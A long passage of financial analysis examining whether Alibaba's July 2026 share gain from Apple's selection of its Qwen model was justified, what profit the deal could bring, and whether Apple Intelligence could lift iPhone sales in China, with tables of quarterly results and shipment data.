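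Timing could matter even to investors who never doubted approval, because money that arrives sooner is worth more. If they had expected approval a year later and discount future profits at 10 percent a year, the earlier date would add about 9 percent of the deal's value. For that to add $12.9 billion, the deal would have to be worth about $142 billion, so the earlier date can't be the main explanation.

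The rises of February 2025 offer a rough check. At their peak, they had added about $45 billion to Alibaba's market value. If the Apple news caused all of that, investors at the time valued the deal at $45 billion or more, because a probability can't rise by more than 100 percentage points. The July gain would then mean the probability rose by at most 29 points, which fits the 70 percent case well. But the February rises came in the middle of an AI rally. If Apple accounted for half of them, the minimum value falls to about $23 billion, and the July gain could reflect an increase of as much as 56 points.

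Investors can also price in the same deal more than once. They priced in some of its expected value in February 2025, then marked that value down when they learned of the scrutiny in Washington. They may have marked it down further as months passed without approval, although a gradual loss of confidence would not show up as a sharp fall on any one day. Approval would then restore value that the shares had lost.

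Even after the July rise, Alibaba's shares were worth less than on the day Tsai confirmed the partnership. The New York close of $117.70 is equivalent to about HK$115 per ordinary share, compared with HK$121 in February 2025. Between those dates, other factors affected the price more than the partnership did.

### Was the July news really old?

Some of what Alibaba announced in July was new. The Information's report had been about iPhones, and Tsai had said Apple needed a local partner for its phones. Alibaba's statement also covered Apple's tablets, computers and headset. A wider deal could be worth more even if investors had never doubted approval.

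The extra devices probably don't explain much of the rise. The regulator had registered Apple's service for phones only, and Baidu's involvement suggested a smaller role for Qwen on each device. An investor adjusting for scope had reasons both to raise the estimate and to lower it.

Confirmation that Qwen was in the product probably mattered more. After the confusion in March, Alibaba's shareholders needed the regulator to register Apple's service and Apple to use Qwen in it. If investors put the chance of each at 80 percent and treated them as independent, the chance of both was 64 percent. An investor could have been fairly confident that Apple would get approval and still quite unsure what Alibaba would gain from it.

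Prices from early that morning could help distinguish between the two explanations. A rise in the half hour between the regulator's notice and the first report of Alibaba's confirmation would suggest relief about approval, while a later jump would suggest a reaction to Qwen's role. Thin trading could make the price moves hard to interpret.

### Attention and momentum

Investors may also have bought because Alibaba and Apple were in the headlines together again. People can't follow every company, so a prominent story can bring in buyers who had forgotten an old fact or never knew it.

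A rise in Alibaba's shares in June 2025 supports this. Alibaba had released versions of its Qwen3 models for MLX, Apple's software for running AI models on its own chips. The next day, Alibaba's shares were up 2.3 percent in Hong Kong while the Hang Seng Tech index slipped 0.1 percent, according to Reuters' *Alibaba climbs on launch of new Qwen3 AI models* (2025). A developer can adapt an open model to Apple's software without a contract with Apple, and the release did not bring the applications in Beijing closer to a decision. Yet Alibaba beat the index by 2.4 percentage points, more than the 1.8 points by which it beat US-listed Chinese shares on 15 July 2026. Some buyers may have taken the release as a sign that the partnership was still alive, in which case the rise supports the probability explanation instead.

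AI news alone did not reliably lift Alibaba's shares. In June 2026 the company introduced Qwen models for controlling robots, and its shares fell in premarket trading, according to Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock Slides Premarket* (2026). If attention drove the July rise, Apple's name probably drew much of it.

Shares that have been rising tend to keep rising for a while, partly because some traders buy whatever has gone up. This tendency, called momentum, may have helped Alibaba, whose shares had jumped after its earnings outlook leaked on 8 July. By 16 July, mainland Chinese investors had been net buyers of its Hong Kong shares for nine trading days in a row, spending HK$14.9 billion in total, according to 金融界. This buying therefore began on about 6 July, before both the leak and the Apple news.

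On 16 July, the first full day after the announcement, those investors bought a net HK$2.83 billion of Alibaba, more than of any other stock, 第一财经 reported. They had already been buying steadily, at an average of about HK$1.5 billion a day over the previous eight days. Momentum can help explain their buying, but not why the price in New York jumped within an hour of the first report about Qwen.

Traders who buy on momentum often sell quickly to lock in a gain, which is called profit-taking, and there were some signs of this in Hong Kong on 16 July. Alibaba was up more than 4 percent in the morning, 财闻 reported, but closed 3.09 percent higher, according to 金融界's *港股收评：恒指收涨1.33%险守二万五关口* (2026). Baidu's gain also shrank from more than 4 percent to 2.6 percent.

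The rest of the market also gave up some of its gains. The Hang Seng Tech index had been up more than 3 percent and closed up 1.98 percent, so Alibaba's lead over it stayed at roughly one percentage point. Now財經's *【港股收市】恒指升327點 收復25000關 AI股逆市插水* (2026) linked the smaller gains in Hong Kong to deepening losses in mainland Chinese shares that afternoon. Some holders surely took profits, but there is little sign that they sold Alibaba more heavily than other technology shares.

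If momentum or a burst of attention had caused most of the rise, Alibaba should have given up its lead over the following days. The figures below also use closing reports from 金融界 (*港股收评：恒指跌1.78%、科指大跌4.37%*, 2026) and 第一财经 (*港股收盘｜恒指涨2.36% 阿里巴巴、腾讯、美团均涨超3%*, 2026; *港股收盘｜恒生科技指数跌1.47% 阿里巴巴跌超4%*, 2026).

| Hong Kong trading day | Alibaba | Hang Seng Tech index |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | +3.09% | +1.98% |
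| 17 July | −3.68% | −4.37% |
| 20 July | more than +3% | +2.79% |
| 24 July | more than −4% | −1.47% |

On 17 July, Alibaba lost its entire first-day gain, but the index fell further. By the close on 20 July, Alibaba was at least 2.3 percent above its level before the news, while the index was only 0.3 percent above, so the lead had lasted three sessions. In New York, Alibaba lost its lead over the Golden Dragon index within a day. The two indexes have different members, and a lead of one or two percentage points is so small that the choice of index could determine whether it lasted.

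Alibaba's shares fell over 2.5 percentage points more than the index on 24 July. If they had matched the index on the three trading days in between, that day's fall would have erased the lead in Hong Kong as well.

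## What could the deal be worth to Qwen and Alibaba?

Investors would have to expect roughly $650 million of extra profit a year from the Apple deal to justify the whole $12.9 billion that Alibaba's market value gained on 15 July. Alibaba might earn that if Apple paid a large fee for Qwen, or if iPhone owners who found Qwen through Apple went on to shop more on Alibaba's sites. Selling the computing power needed to answer their questions would probably bring in much less. The companies have not disclosed any payment terms, so outsiders can only work out how much the deal would need to earn to justify the gain.

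### What analysts said

The next day, 16 July, the US investment bank Jefferies highlighted the cooperation with Apple in a note and saw "enormous" opportunities in it, according to IT-Times' *Alibaba-Aktie im Aufwind* (2026). On 8 July, before the Apple news, the bank had repeated that Alibaba was its top pick among AI investments, citing demand for cloud computing and AI, according to 中金在线's *大行评级丨杰富瑞：重申阿里巴巴为AI投资主题首选股，云业务及AI需求强劲* (2026).

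Jefferies raised its Alibaba price target, the price it expects the shares to reach, after the company published its June-quarter results. Deep News' *Jefferies Reaffirms Buy on Alibaba, Lifts Target Price to HK$184* reports that the bank kept its Buy rating and raised the target from $185 to $190 per ADS, and from HK$179 to HK$184 per ordinary share. 中金在线's *大行评级丨杰富瑞：阿里巴巴云业务加速趋势持续，目标价升至184港元* (2026) covered the note on 21 August. The old target was already 57 percent above the 15 July close.

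The August note was about the cloud business. Jefferies expected cloud growth to keep accelerating and repeated management's forecast that annualized AI product sales would soon reach nearly $10 billion. Deep News's summary did not mention Apple. An extra $5 on each of 2.4 billion ADSs is $12 billion, so cloud growth led Jefferies to add almost as much to its valuation as the market had added to Alibaba's value on the day of the Apple news. In October the bank raised its target again, and IT-Times' *Alibaba* (2026) linked the bank's confidence about the coming results to cloud growth.

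Citi kept its Buy rating on Alibaba on 2 November, a few days after Apple's plans for a December release became public. According to EconoTimes' *Apple Plans China Qwen Tests as Citi Keeps Alibaba Buy Rating* (2026), the bank argued that wider use of Qwen could create more work for Alibaba's cloud in inference, the computing that a trained AI model does each time it answers a request. EconoTimes gave no price target and noted that the benefit depends on Qwen use growing. Catherine Lim of Bloomberg Intelligence had also focused on cloud revenue in 2025.

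The investment website Simply Wall St estimated a fair value of $191.56 per ADS a week after the Apple news. According to its article *Alibaba Group Holding (BABA) Is Up 5.0% After Apple Selects Qwen* (2026), that figure depends on Alibaba earning RMB177.2 billion (about $26 billion) a year by 2029, while the most cautious analysts expected only about RMB109.5 billion. The two forecasts differ by about $10 billion a year, some fifteen times the profit needed to justify the July gain. An analyst's forecast for Alibaba could therefore be good or bad regardless of whether they judged the Apple deal correctly.

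### How much profit would justify the July gain?

Investors often value a company as a multiple of its yearly profit. If they pay 20 times earnings, each extra dollar of lasting yearly profit adds $20 to the company's market value. The calculation for the July gain is:

extra yearly profit = gain in market value ÷ multiple = $12.9 billion ÷ 20 = $645 million

The multiple of 20 is an assumption. Alibaba earned an adjusted net profit of RMB60.7 billion ($8.8 billion) in the year to March 2026, and its market value after the July rise was 32 times that. The multiple would be only 11 on the profit Simply Wall St projects for 2029. At 32 times earnings, the deal would need to add about $400 million a year in profit.

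The $12.9 billion gain may also be the wrong amount to explain. Subtracting the general rise in Chinese shares leaves about $4.8 billion. But some of the deal's value was probably already in the share price before July. The last two rows of the table assume that the Apple news caused the whole gain and removed all doubt about approval.

| Value to justify | What it represents | Extra yearly profit at 20 times earnings | Share of adjusted profit in the year to March 2026 |
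|---|---|---|---|
| $4.8 billion | July gain beyond the rise in US-listed Chinese shares | $240 million | 3% |
| $12.9 billion | Whole July gain | $645 million | 7% |
| $26 billion | Whole deal, if investors had thought approval 50% likely | $1.3 billion | 15% |
| $43 billion | Whole deal, if they had thought it 70% likely | $2.2 billion | 24% |

An extra 7 percent of profit would be a lot for one partnership, but not absurd. An extra 24 percent seems unrealistic for a feature that Alibaba shares with Baidu.

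Alibaba's cloud division would need about $4.4 billion of extra revenue a year, or 12 percent of its current sales, to produce $645 million of adjusted EBITA, which is profit before interest, tax, amortisation and some one-off items. This assumes the 14.5 percent margin it earned in the September quarter. It would need more revenue to make $645 million after tax.

Extra business can be more profitable than average because Alibaba already has the engineers and buildings. If it kept 40 percent of the new revenue as profit, it would need $1.6 billion in new revenue. That margin is probably generous for AI, since every additional answer uses more computing.

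### Paid inference on Alibaba's cloud

Citi's argument works only if several things are true at once:

1. Apple sends a large share of requests to a data centre instead of handling them on the phone.
2. Alibaba's cloud does the computing for those requests.
3. Apple or its customers pay for it.
4. The price is higher than Alibaba's costs.

The third condition is the easiest to overlook. Alibaba already runs a very popular AI service whose costs rise with use. Its AI Labs and Applications division, which develops the Qwen models and runs the Qwen app, lost RMB13.9 billion ($2.0 billion) in the June quarter, compared with RMB3.2 billion a year earlier. In its *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026), Alibaba attributed this to investment in AI and higher inference costs for the app. If Alibaba answers Apple users' questions for free, shareholders could lose money on the extra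 work even if Citi is right about it.

Alibaba's accounts could make such work look better than it is. When one Alibaba division buys services from another, the seller counts the payment as revenue. Alibaba subtracts these internal sales, which came to RMB18.3 billion in the June quarter, from the group's total. If the Qwen division bought computing from the cloud division to serve Apple users, cloud revenue would rise while the group earned nothing extra. Revenue from outside customers is therefore the better figure to watch.

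If 100 million people each sent Qwen ten requests a day through Apple's software, Qwen would handle 365 billion requests a year. To bring in $4.4 billion, Alibaba would have to charge about 1.2 cents per request, or $44 per user per year. Over four years, Apple would pay about $180 per phone for one supplier's part in one set of features. Apple seems unlikely to agree to that. At the more generous 40 percent margin, the price falls to $16 per user per year, which is still a lot to pay for every phone.

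### New users for Qwen

The Qwen app had passed 300 million monthly users by March 2026, according to Deep News' *Alibaba Reports Q3 FY2026 Revenue of 284.84 Billion Yuan*. Apple could introduce Qwen to people who have never opened the app or who use a rival such as ByteDance's Doubao.

Those people would bring in little revenue on the app's present terms. AI Labs and Applications had revenue of $492 million in the June quarter, some of it from products for businesses. Even if all of it had come from the app's 300 million users, each would have brought in less than $7 a year. At that rate, fifty million new users would add about $330 million of revenue a year, before the cost of answering their questions. The division already loses $2 billion a quarter, and they might well increase that loss.

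Shopping is a more promising source of profit. Alibaba has connected the Qwen app to its online stores and reported that 250 million users had made their first AI-assisted purchase or similar transaction through the app. The e-commerce division's adjusted EBITA was $5.9 billion in the June quarter. If that profit continued at the same rate, raising it by less than 3 percent would add $645 million a year before tax.

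For that to happen, iPhone owners would have to buy things from Alibaba that they would otherwise have bought elsewhere or not at all. Many of them must already use its shopping sites. Apple would also have to let users go from an answer in Siri to an Alibaba store. Alibaba promised in its statement to 证券时报 that people could use Qwen without switching apps. That is convenient, but someone who never leaves Apple's software won't see what Alibaba has for sale.

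### Sales to other businesses

Companies choosing an AI supplier may be reassured that Apple chose Qwen after talking to several Chinese developers. Apple has a reputation for being demanding, and its engineers presumably tested the models more thoroughly than most corporate buyers could. If a bank or carmaker then rents Qwen on Alibaba's cloud, it pays Alibaba for computing from the start.

The deal's effect on Alibaba's business would be very hard to detect. Alibaba's revenue from AI products had more than doubled year over year in each of the twelve quarters to June 2026. The company cited research by the consultancy Omdia that estimated its share of China's AI cloud market at 38.1 percent in 2025, the largest of any company. Buyers in China would already have known about Qwen. Foreign buyers might learn more from Apple's choice, but they would also have to consider the US government's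 suspicions about Alibaba.

A company can also use Qwen without becoming an Alibaba customer, by running the open-weight models on its own machines or another firm's cloud. Alibaba made even its flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, open-weight in August. Apple's choice may therefore increase the use of Qwen much more than it increases Alibaba's revenue.

### Fees from Apple

A direct fee would be the simplest way for Alibaba to make $645 million, since licensing an existing model costs it little. Two of Apple's other AI partnerships show how differently Apple can treat suppliers.

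Bloomberg reported in June 2024 that Apple was not paying OpenAI for ChatGPT, and that Apple considered access to hundreds of millions of devices worth at least as much as cash. OpenAI could still gain if people who tried ChatGPT through Siri bought subscriptions. In November 2025, however, Bloomberg reported that Apple planned to pay Google about $1 billion a year for a version of its Gemini model, which Apple needed for its rebuilt assistant.

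Qwen's position looks closer to ChatGPT's. In August, Apple published a guide explaining how Mac users in mainland China could connect Qwen to Siri and the writing tools, then withdrew it without explanation, according to Webull. Apple can do without a service that users choose to connect more easily than a model that its own assistant runs on. China accounts for only part of Apple's customers, so even a fee at Google's rate per user would come to well under $1 billion.

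Alibaba has some bargaining power that OpenAI lacked, because Apple needed a local partner in China. Apple might pay for Alibaba's help with Chinese rules, or for guaranteed computing capacity, even if it got the model for free. But Baidu could offer similar help, and an open-weight model gives Apple a good argument against a high licence fee.

Alibaba might also pay Apple for placement, or give it a share of sales, if it values new shoppers enough. Google has long paid Apple to be the default search engine in Safari, because people who search see Google's advertisements. Any payment from Alibaba would come out of the $645 million.

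### Reasons to expect less

The regulator registered Apple's service as on-device AI. A request that the phone handles itself doesn't use Alibaba's data centres or earn it cloud fees, which would undercut Citi's argument. Apple had also trained its own model for China, so many simple requests may never involve Qwen.

Alibaba's best models are too large to run on a phone. Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Even if engineers compressed each one to half a byte, the model would take up 1.2 terabytes, far more than a phone's working memory. If Apple wants Qwen to answer difficult questions, the model will have to run in a data centre. For easier questions, a small Qwen model on the phone might suit Alibaba well, because Alibaba could collect a fee or gain publicity without paying for the computing.

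Users may decline Qwen because they already have a favourite AI app or don't want to send their questions to Alibaba. If 100 million people could connect it and only a fifth did, each would have to bring Alibaba $32 of profit a year to reach the same total. Low use would reduce Alibaba's income if it came from payments per request or from shopping, but not if Apple paid a fixed fee.

Apple can also give more of the work to another supplier. Counterpoint Research's *With China in Apple’s AI Cart, Competition Set to Heat Up* (2026) named both Alibaba and Baidu as Apple's technical partners two days after the registration. The best Chinese model can change within weeks. The start-up Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, and by early August Alibaba was promoting Qwen3.8-Max as slightly better on important tests, according to Fortune's *Alibaba says its latest Qwen AI model beats Moonshot’s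 Kimi K3* (2026).

Apple could not easily replace Qwen every time a competitor moved ahead. It had waited more than a year for approval in China, and a new partner could mean new testing and another regulatory review. Baidu is the more immediate threat to Qwen because it is already involved. Regulation could also reduce Qwen's role without any decision by Apple. Simply Wall St warned in July that changes to China's data or AI rules could affect how deeply Apple integrates Qwen.

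The valuation depends heavily on Alibaba keeping the business, because a multiple of 20 makes sense only if the profit lasts. If the deal ended after five years and investors discounted future profits at 10 percent a year, Alibaba would have to earn about $3.4 billion a year from it to justify $12.9 billion. None of the four revenue sources looks capable of producing that much profit.

Alibaba plans to spend more on AI and cloud computing than the RMB380 billion over three years that it first budgeted. Simply Wall St thought the Apple deal strengthened the case for the shares but did not remove the risk that this spending would squeeze profit margins and cash flow. Capital spending was $10 billion in the June quarter alone, or $645 million about every six days.

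Jefferies relayed an estimate from Alibaba's management that the company's AI investments pay for themselves in about three years, and that it could shorten this to two and a half by using more of its own chips and selling a more profitable mix of products. This seems realistic for computing that outside customers rent, but it would not apply to free answers for iPhone users unless those users spent money with Alibaba in some other way.

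### Alibaba's results for June and September

Alibaba has published two sets of quarterly results since the announcement. The June figures come from its results release. The September figures come from 信報財經新聞's *9988業績丨阿里巴巴第二季經調整盈利增92%* and 凤凰网科技, except for cash flow, which comes from SmartArena's *Alibaba zvýšila štvrťročné tržby o 10 %, cloud o 53 %* (2026). Amounts are in billions of renminbi, at about 6.8 to the dollar in June and 6.7 in September, and percentages are changes from the same quarter of 2025.

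| | June quarter 2026 | Change | September quarter 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 269.0 | +9% | 271.5 | +10% |
| Adjusted EBITA | 27.3 | −30% | 32.6 | +260% |
| Adjusted net profit | 20.7 | −38% | 19.9 | +92% |
| Cloud revenue | 48.4 | +45% | 61.0 | +53% |
| AI products, within cloud | 12.4 | more than doubled | 17.9 | more than doubled |
| AI Labs and Applications revenue | 3.3 | +16% | 4.4 | +51% |
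| Capital spending | 67.7 | +75% | 50.5 | +60% |
| Free cash flow | −44.7 | larger outflow | −34.5 | larger outflow |

Cloud revenue grew by RMB12.5 billion (about $1.9 billion) between the two quarters. To earn $645 million of yearly profit at the cloud division's September margin, the Apple deal would need to bring in about $1.1 billion of revenue a quarter. Cloud revenue had already grown by more than that in three months, before any iPhone owner in China could use Qwen through the finished product. EconoTimes' *Alibaba Cloud Revenue Jumps 53% as Spending Deepens Cash Outflow* (2026) reports that revenue from outside customers rose 64 percent in the September quarter, faster than the division's total, so internal sales did not cause the acceleration.

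Profit was less encouraging. The 260 percent rise in adjusted EBITA came largely from smaller losses on rapid delivery, which had depressed the figure a year earlier. 凤凰网科技 reported that adjusted net profit was RMB19.9 billion, well below the RMB26.6 billion analysts expected. The shortfall of about $1 billion in one quarter was more than the Apple deal would need to earn in a year.

Proactive's *Alibaba beats revenue estimates but misses earnings forecasts as AI investment weighs* (2026) linked the earnings miss to spending on AI. Alibaba's net profit, which includes gains on investments, roughly tripled, but SmartArena noted that those gains were a large part of the increase and that the loss on AI applications had widened. Alibaba's shares rose sharply in premarket trading in New York after the results, then fell back.

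Management did not credit Apple with any of the growth. For the June quarter, Alibaba attributed higher cloud revenue to customers adopting AI products, and its business review did not mention Apple. It gave much the same reason for the September quarter, according to Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth*. In *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期*, 程 (2026) reports that chief executive Eddie Wu talked about new chips, models and AI agents. Finance chief Toby Xu said Alibaba would invest prudently and try to return to positive free cash flow as soon as possible, according to 信報財經新聞. Neither report included a comment on Apple from either executive.

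Their silence is weak evidence against the deal, because they had little to report. The June quarter ended two weeks before the regulator announced Apple's registration. The September quarter ended before Apple opened the Qwen features to developers on 4 November, and Apple planned the public release for December. By then, Alibaba could have received a fee for preparatory work or won a few business customers, but it could not have earned anything from ordinary iPhone users. The December quarter will include a few weeks of public use at most, so the results for January to March 2027 will be the first to cover a full quarter of public use.

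## Could Apple Intelligence raise iPhone sales in China?

Apple Intelligence could increase Apple's sales in China, but recent figures give little reason to expect a large increase. In the year to September 2026, Apple's revenue in Greater China rose 28 percent although its AI features were unavailable on the mainland. If the features permanently raised that revenue by 5 percent, the extra profit would be worth about $53 billion at the valuation investors gave Apple in July, less than a third of the market value Apple gained on 15 July.

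### What analysts expected

Apple's Chinese rivals already sold phones with AI assistants, so some people had presumably bought another brand or put off replacing an old iPhone. The delay had put Apple at a disadvantage against Huawei, Xiaomi and Oppo, according to ChannelNews' *Apple AI Tools Cleared For China Launch With Alibaba And Baidu*. Barchart, a market data company, wrote in an article carried by Webull that the jump in Apple's shares suggested Wall Street expected AI to speed up iPhone upgrades.

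Varun Mishra of Counterpoint Research made a fuller case two days after the regulator's notice, though he gave no sales forecast. He estimated that close to 95 million iPhones in China can run Apple Intelligence and said Apple's customers there had been waiting anxiously for it. He also thought Apple could become a big challenge for Huawei, which can't get the advanced chips that heavy AI work requires.

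Mishra's 95 million figure also suggests a limit on upgrades. Those owners can get the features through a software update, so they don't need a new phone. Only people with older iPhones have a new reason to buy. In June, the market research firm IDC (2026) expected Siri AI, Apple's rebuilt assistant, to give Apple a stronger upgrade argument, especially with owners of the iPhone 15 and older models. IDC was writing about Apple's customers in general, a month before the Chinese registration.

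In March 2025, Daniel Ives of the US brokerage Wedbush wrote that the Alibaba partnership could return the iPhone to growth in China from the June quarter, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple’s iPhone returns to growth in China in June* (2025). Apple's Greater China revenue did rise about 4 percent that quarter, after falling 11 and 2 percent in the previous two, based on figures in OpenCapital's *Greater China — Net Sales*. Ives got the timing right, but Apple had not yet launched Apple Intelligence in China, so the partnership can hardly have caused the recovery.

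Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst known for his research on Apple's suppliers, had been cautious about Apple Intelligence's effect on iPhone shipments since Apple first showed the features in June 2024. In early 2025 he argued that investors were too optimistic about that year's shipments and about how much Apple Intelligence would add to them, according to AppleWorld.Today's *Analyst doubtful that Apple Intelligence will boost iPhone sales* (2025).

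In September 2025, Kuo said that Apple's worst period in China had passed and that new iPhones would put more pressure on Xiaomi, Asianet Newsable reported. He evidently thought Apple could recover there without AI. Sohail (2026), in *Apple Intelligence Scales The Regulatory Hurdle In China*, was also sceptical and expected the approval to encourage only the small number of buyers who care about AI.

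Analysts' forecasts did not point to a surge either. On 24 July, *Apple earnings preview* (Otto, 2026) gave the average forecast for worldwide iPhone revenue as $251.2 billion in fiscal 2026 and $274.4 billion in fiscal 2027. Analysts therefore expected growth of about 20 percent in fiscal 2026, which ends in late September, before the Chinese launch, and 9 percent in the year after it. The 9 percent could still include a modest increase in China, because 5 percent of Greater China revenue is only 1.5 percent of worldwide iPhone revenue.

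### Sales without the features

The table gives Apple's revenue in Greater China, which includes Hong Kong and Taiwan, for the eight quarters from late 2024. The December figures come from Apple's *FY26 Q1 Consolidated Financial Statements* and the June figures from Apple's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly filing to the US securities regulator. The March figures are the nine-month totals in that filing minus the December and June figures. The September 2026 figure comes from 凤凰网's *苹果新CEO上任后首份财报* (2026). The September 2025 figure is calculated from that revenue and the growth rate in Xinhua's *Apple reports revenue, net income growth in Q4* (2026).

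| Quarter ending in | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December | $18.5 billion | $25.5 billion | +38% |
| March | $16.0 billion | $20.5 billion | +28% |
| June | $15.4 billion | $18.8 billion | +22% |
| September | $14.5 billion | $17.5 billion | +21% |
| Full year | $64.4 billion | $82.4 billion | +28% |

Apple Intelligence was unavailable on mainland iPhones throughout these two years, except for a few hours in March 2026 when it was released by accident. The revenue includes all of Apple's products and services, but Apple attributed the growth in the first nine months of fiscal 2026 mainly to the iPhone. A stronger renminbi also raised the dollar figures.

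IDC's estimates of shipments, the phones that manufacturers deliver to sellers, show a similar pattern until the summer of 2026. The figures below come from TelecomLead's *China Smartphone Shipments Drop 0.6% in Q3 2025*, Wong and Guo's *China Smartphone Market Declined 0.8% in 4Q25* (2026), and three other IDC publications from 2026: *Huawei and Apple Support China Smartphone Market Resilience*, *Why Huawei and Apple Grew While China’s Smartphone Market Fell Again* and *Rising Component Costs Push Smartphone Prices Higher*.

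| Calendar quarter | All smartphones | Apple | Apple's market share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | −0.6% | +0.6% | 15.8% |
| October–December 2025 | −0.8% | double-digit growth | largest of any brand |
| January–March 2026 | −3.3% | +33.3% | behind Huawei |
| April–June 2026 | −4.3% | +24.4% | 18.1% |
| July–September 2026 | −15.4% | −4.3% | 17.8% |

Apple's share was 13.9 percent in the June quarter of 2025. It rose by more than 4 percentage points over the next year, while Apple's competitors had AI features and Apple did not. Techlicious noted the same contrast and added that some rival assistants ran on Alibaba's and Baidu's models.

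Results at the other brands also make it doubtful that many buyers chose a phone for its AI features. In the June quarter of 2026, shipments fell 9.7 percent at Oppo, 11.4 percent at Vivo and 21.7 percent at Xiaomi, according to IDC. All three sold phones with AI features, as did Huawei, whose shipments grew 19.4 percent. IDC attributed the difference to Huawei and Apple holding their prices steady while most competitors raised theirs.

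Apple Intelligence might still have increased sales. With the features, Apple's revenue might have grown 33 percent, for example, instead of 28. Some people may also have bought an iPhone 16 or 17 because they expected the features to arrive later, in which case AI was contributing to sales before it launched. But the figures show that most iPhone buyers in China were willing to buy without it. Sales recovered while the features were still missing, which weakens the case that their absence caused Apple's weak sales in 2024 and early 2025.

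The September quarter of 2026 was the first full quarter to end after the regulator's notice, and Apple's revenue disappointed investors. Analysts had expected $18.75 billion from Greater China, according to TechNode's *Apple’s Greater China revenue rises 21% but misses expectations* (2026), so Apple fell short by about 6 percent. The features were still unavailable, so the result doesn't show how much they appeal to buyers. But the notice alone did not attract as many buyers as analysts had hoped, if they had factored it in at all.

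Revenue rose 21 percent in a quarter when IDC had iPhone shipments falling 4.3 percent. If all of it had come from the phones IDC counted, Apple's revenue per phone would have risen 26 percent. Higher prices and a shift to expensive models can explain some of that rise. The two measures also differ in coverage, because Apple's figure includes other products, Hong Kong and Taiwan, and its quarter ended on 26 September.

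Apple's and IDC's figures had also differed in 2024, when Apple's results in China were better than IDC's estimates had suggested. According to Fortune (2024), IDC's Will Wong said the firm used the prices consumers paid, while Apple probably used prices at another level, such as factory prices. That would affect comparisons of sales value, but not of the number of phones.

Research firms also disagree about how much the market shrank that quarter. Counterpoint estimated that it shrank 10 percent and that Apple's share was 19.5 percent, according to 金融界's *中国智能手机三季度出货量降10%，创2012年以来同期新低* (2026). Omdia estimated a 12 percent decline, according to Telecompaper's *China smartphone shipments plunge to lowest Q3 level since 2013*. IDC's estimate was 15.4 percent, more than 5 percentage points above Counterpoint's. Even if Apple Intelligence raised iPhone sales by 5 percent, outsiders might struggle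 to see the increase in one quarter's shipments.

### Do people choose a phone for its AI?

The US bank Morgan Stanley surveys smartphone owners about their plans each year in its AlphaWise survey. In an earlier survey, prospective iPhone owners were willing to pay nearly $9 a month for unlimited access to Apple Intelligence, according to TipRanks. Erik Woodring, the bank's Apple analyst, called the features an emerging catalyst for upgrades and thought wider availability would release pent-up demand.

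The survey from late 2025 was less encouraging for that theory. Parameter reported that the upgrade rate in China rose 9 percentage points from a year earlier, while customers' interest in paying for Apple Intelligence fell. That weakened one of Woodring's reasons for optimism about iPhone sales, but he still expected Apple to be the only major smartphone company to gain market share in 2026, according to Longport's *Morgan Stanley gives Apple an "Overweight" rating*.

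Someone who would never pay $9 a month for a feature might still choose the phone that includes it for free. Parameter's summary also does not report the payment result separately for China, where customers could differ from Americans.

Counterpoint ranked China among the markets with the highest consumer awareness of AI and preference for it. That could help Apple, but people who like AI can already use it on an iPhone by downloading Qwen, Doubao or another app. Apple's version saves them from switching between apps and can work with content already on the phone. It would give buyers a reason to choose an iPhone only if they value that convenience, not just AI.

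Apple's sales in other regions provide another test. Apple Intelligence reached the United States about six months before the European Union, so in the December quarter of 2024 most of Apple's customers in the Americas could get it, but EU customers could not. By the December quarter of 2025, both groups could. If the features had a large effect on sales, Apple's revenue should have grown much faster in Europe than in the Americas between those two quarters.

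| Region | Apple Intelligence, late 2024 | Apple Intelligence, late 2025 | Revenue growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | yes, in the US | yes | 11.2% |
| Europe | not in the EU | yes | 12.7% |
| Greater China | not on the mainland | not on the mainland | 37.9% |

The growth rates come from Apple's December-quarter statements. Revenue grew only 1.5 percentage points faster in Europe than in the Americas, and exchange rates could explain the difference. Apple said stronger foreign currencies had helped its European revenue in the nine months to June 2026, which included the December quarter. Revenue in Greater China grew three times as fast as in either region.

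This comparison is crude because Apple's Europe segment includes India, the Middle East and Africa, and many things besides AI affect a region's sales. The features available in 2025 were also less capable than Siri AI, which might persuade more people to upgrade. But the first Chinese release doesn't include Siri AI, so the 2025 features are a better guide to what Chinese buyers will get at first.

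### New models, prices and subsidies

The iPhone 17 is a better explanation for Apple's recovery in China. Wong told Pan and Goh of Reuters that the basic model won over customers in the autumn of 2025 because it was good value. Apple took first place in the market the following quarter. Wong and Guo credited this to the popularity of the iPhone 17 series and to discounts on the more expensive Pro models.

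By the end of that year, brokers were debating how long the rebound could last. Jefferies raised its price target for Apple to $283.36 but kept a Hold rating because of legal and policy risks, while Morgan Stanley raised its target to $315, according to investingLive's *Apple China iPhone demand rebound bolsters US$300–$315 price target outlook* (2025). Both brokers raised their targets because of stronger iPhone sales, which Apple had achieved without AI approval in China.

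Government subsidies probably contributed less, because Apple's fastest growth came after they had weakened considerably. They helped the Chinese market early in 2025, when buyers were also shopping for the Lunar New Year. Wong and Guo described their effect as limited in the December quarter, and IDC reported that support had weakened further by the spring of 2026.

The rising cost of memory chips has had a larger effect. It led most Android phone makers to raise prices from late March 2026, which made iPhones relatively cheaper. Apple had also signalled that it would raise its own prices in the second half of the year, so some people bought an iPhone 17 sooner than they had planned, according to IDC. Those early purchases increased shipments in the June quarter and probably reduced them in the next one.

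Apple can't avoid the higher costs indefinitely. In its July filing, Apple said it was short of some components, including memory, and expected shortages to worsen and costs to rise. It warned that raising prices could reduce demand. Buyers would need a better reason to upgrade to a more expensive iPhone, and Apple Intelligence could give some of them one. It might then prevent a fall in sales, but that effect wouldn't be visible in Apple's accounts.

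Component shortages also limit how much extra demand can raise sales. Apple's Chinese shipments rose 33.3 percent in the March quarter of 2026, and IDC thought they would have risen more with enough components. When a company is already selling every phone it can make, new features can't increase the number sold, though they may lengthen waiting times or support a higher price.

Rivals may eventually make AI more important to buyers. IDC thinks phones built around AI agents, software that carries out tasks for the user, could start the next wave of upgrades, but only when the hardware, operating system, apps and AI models work closely together. It expects the market to recover in 2028 or 2029. Apple already has some of those parts because it designs its own phones, chips and operating system, but in China it depends on other companies for much of the rest.

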